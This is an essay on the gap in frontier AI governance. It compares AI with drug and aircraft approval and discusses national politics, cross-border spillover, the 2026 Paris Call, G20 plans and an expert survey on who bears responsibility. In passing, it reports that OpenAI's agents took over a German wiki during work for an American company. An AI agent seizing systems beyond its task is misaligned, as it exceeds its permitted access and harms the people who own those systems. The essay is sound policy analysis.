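Other industries have accepted approval before sale for decades. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test the drug for safety. Officials could seize the bottles only because the label said "elixir", which implied that the medicine contained alcohol when it didn't. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children around the world, Congress also required proof that a drug worked.

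In aviation, by contrast, American manufacturers and airlines asked for federal rules in the 1920s, because crashes were frequent and they thought people would not fly without such rules. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 led to official certificates for aircraft designs, and later disasters made the system stricter.

| | New medicine | New aircraft | Frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to approval before sale | Mass poisoning, then birth defects | Frequent crashes and an industry that needed public trust | No comparable disaster so far |
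| What the regulator examines | A fixed compound for stated uses | A fixed design | A model that its developer keeps changing and customers use for new purposes |
| How it decides | Trials with outcomes chosen in advance | Set loads and failures the design must survive | No agreed test for loss of control |

AI companies have also attracted hundreds of millions of users without being officially certified, so they have less commercial reason to want certification than the early airlines did.

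These differences make approval harder but not impossible. When Congress required proof of safety in 1938, modern drug trials hardly existed. Companies developed them partly because the law, especially after 1962, required convincing evidence. A government could similarly put the burden of proof on AI developers and let the tests improve over time. Early decisions would be slow and sometimes arbitrary, which would be a serious drawback for products that stay useful for only months.

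Approval also fails when the regulator depends too much on the company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had been hurrying to match a new Airbus model, and the American regulator had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. An AI regulator that relied on developers' tests would face the same problem and would have less experience to draw on.

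### A political choice?

The rival explanation is that governments could close the gap but have chosen not to. China's speed in regulating AI is evidence for this, as are the decisions by the governors of California and New York to veto or weaken stricter bills.

This explanation seems right for harm that a service does to its own users. A government that controls access to its market can require an assessment before granting access, wherever the developer is based, and an AI industry can grow under such a rule, as China's has.

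It is less convincing for frontier capabilities. China's leaders face no competitive elections and can overrule a company that lobbies them, yet they too have avoided binding limits on what developers build. Domestic politics of the American or European kind cannot explain that. They may worry more about dissent than about catastrophe, but the government's own standards committee has now described the danger of losing control of AI and still put innovation first, as one would expect from a country afraid of falling behind.

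### Why one country's rules leave the gap open

Models and their effects cross borders. OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki during work at an American company, and no German licensing rule for chatbots would have prevented it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, a country can punish people who misuse them within its territory but cannot recall the copies.

Developers can also choose where to launch. Google opened Bard to American and British users in March 2023 but kept it out of the EU until July, while it answered a privacy regulator's questions. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold some new models from the EU because the rules there were too unpredictable. A country's strict rules may therefore protect its own residents without delaying the launch elsewhere.

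Fear of falling behind also limits national action. *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026) summarizes a New York Times report based on more than 20 interviews. The report found that many governments were waiting for the United States and China to set the tone, and that European commissioners were asking whether tougher rules would hurt Europe if nobody followed. President Emmanuel Macron of France warned in 2025 that Europe could end up with the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate.

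A mandatory review before release would shrink a leading country's advantage, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the United States required a 90-day review before any frontier model went on sale, and Chinese developers kept their current pace. The best open-weight model recently trailed the best closed ones by 93 days, so a Chinese equivalent would come out almost as soon as the review ended. In cybersecurity, where the lag is six to seven months, the United States would still lead by three to four months.

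That is a real loss for the companies, but it happens only once. American laboratories would keep developing new models during each review, so they would not fall further behind every year. Chinese developers also learn from the American models on sale, so later releases would slow them down too. The fear of falling behind is therefore more justified for limits on development than for reviews before release.

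The United States and China, the two leading countries in AI, have so far agreed to talk. After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. SCSP (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* that neither side agreed to slow down. China's foreign ministry had dismissed American executives' calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", and President Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China. An incident channel is useful even between rivals, but it doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

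### When strict rules spread

Strict rules can also spread beyond the country that makes them. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market may follow that market's rules everywhere, because running two versions of a product costs more than following the stricter rules. Other governments may then copy the law, as New York and Illinois copied California's.

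The effect depends on whether the company can separate its markets. A developer can delay a release in Europe or switch off a feature there more easily than it can train a safer model for Europeans alone. An assessment it carries out for the EU's AI Office also covers the same model that Americans use. Duties to test and secure models should therefore spread more readily than rules about when and where to release them.

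China's filing rules have spread less, despite the size of its market, because the leading American developers stay out of that market. Some of the rules' effects still reach other countries through the weights of open models. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, avoided questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre even when people outside China ran it on their own computers. Within weeks, the American company Perplexity published a version it had retrained to answer them. Anyone with the weights can remove a safety measure in much the same way, so a country cannot count on an open model still complying with its rules after export.

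### What governments agreed in 2026

If national rules are not enough, countries have to act together. The *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) came out of a meeting Macron hosted on November 9, 2026. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public collection of non-sensitive results, and faster warnings about serious incidents. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, including during training and internal use, stages that most existing rules barely cover. The states accept that the law should make clear who is accountable for large-scale damage, including across borders.

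The Paris Call leaves its signatories a lot of freedom. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and states and companies will merely explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The text sets no deadlines, and Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that it also has no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

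Stanciuc counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as signatories. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also lists Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits one company, Sakana AI. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) reports that the declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain the extra countries.

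Who did not sign matters more than exactly how many did. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary took part in the discussions. Without the two leading countries, the call cannot remove the fear that a rival will race ahead. It is most likely to have influence through OpenAI and Anthropic, if they keep their promises, which nobody can enforce.

Two weeks later UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. The Paris Call had no such deadline. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework, and Trump had already told the UN that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI.

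After the Paris meeting, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain hoped to take international AI standards to the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency. On November 30 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which the Prime Minister's Office says would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has the right members because it includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either country could reduce the compact to generalities.

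Britain still has no AI law of this kind. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and a parliamentary committee called for a bill in September 2026. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first. Waiting makes some sense for a medium-sized market, since companies could launch elsewhere and Britain would rather not write rules it must soon change. But Britain could already require incident reports on its own from companies that sell there, as California does, so putting off that requirement is a political choice.

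### Whom experts hold responsible

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts who should deal with AI's risks. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, the experts rated 24 risks, including a competitive race between developers or states, and scored each group's responsibility from 1 (none) to 5 (primary).

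For nearly all the risks, the median score was 4 or 5 for developers of general-purpose AI and for governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI without necessarily using it scored only 2 or 3 on most risks, though the experts considered them highly or extremely vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues note that the public is similarly exposed to unsafe aircraft and medicines, but in those industries binding standards, enforcement and liability put pressure on the people who can prevent harm. They describe comparable mechanisms for AI as "nascent or absent".

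The scores do not show who is to blame for the governance gap, because Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility as a mixture of who ought to act, who is able to act and whose behavior contributes to the harm. A government could score highly because it has the power to act, even if it did nothing to cause the problem.

The experts also estimated the chance that each risk would lead to a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. For competitive races, the average estimate was 16.6% if governments and organizations carried on as before, and about 7% if they made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI's risks. These are opinions, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, but the experts evidently thought policy could reduce the danger from the race. The question assumed that governments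 and organizations in general would make the effort, so the answers do not show how much one country could reduce the risk alone.
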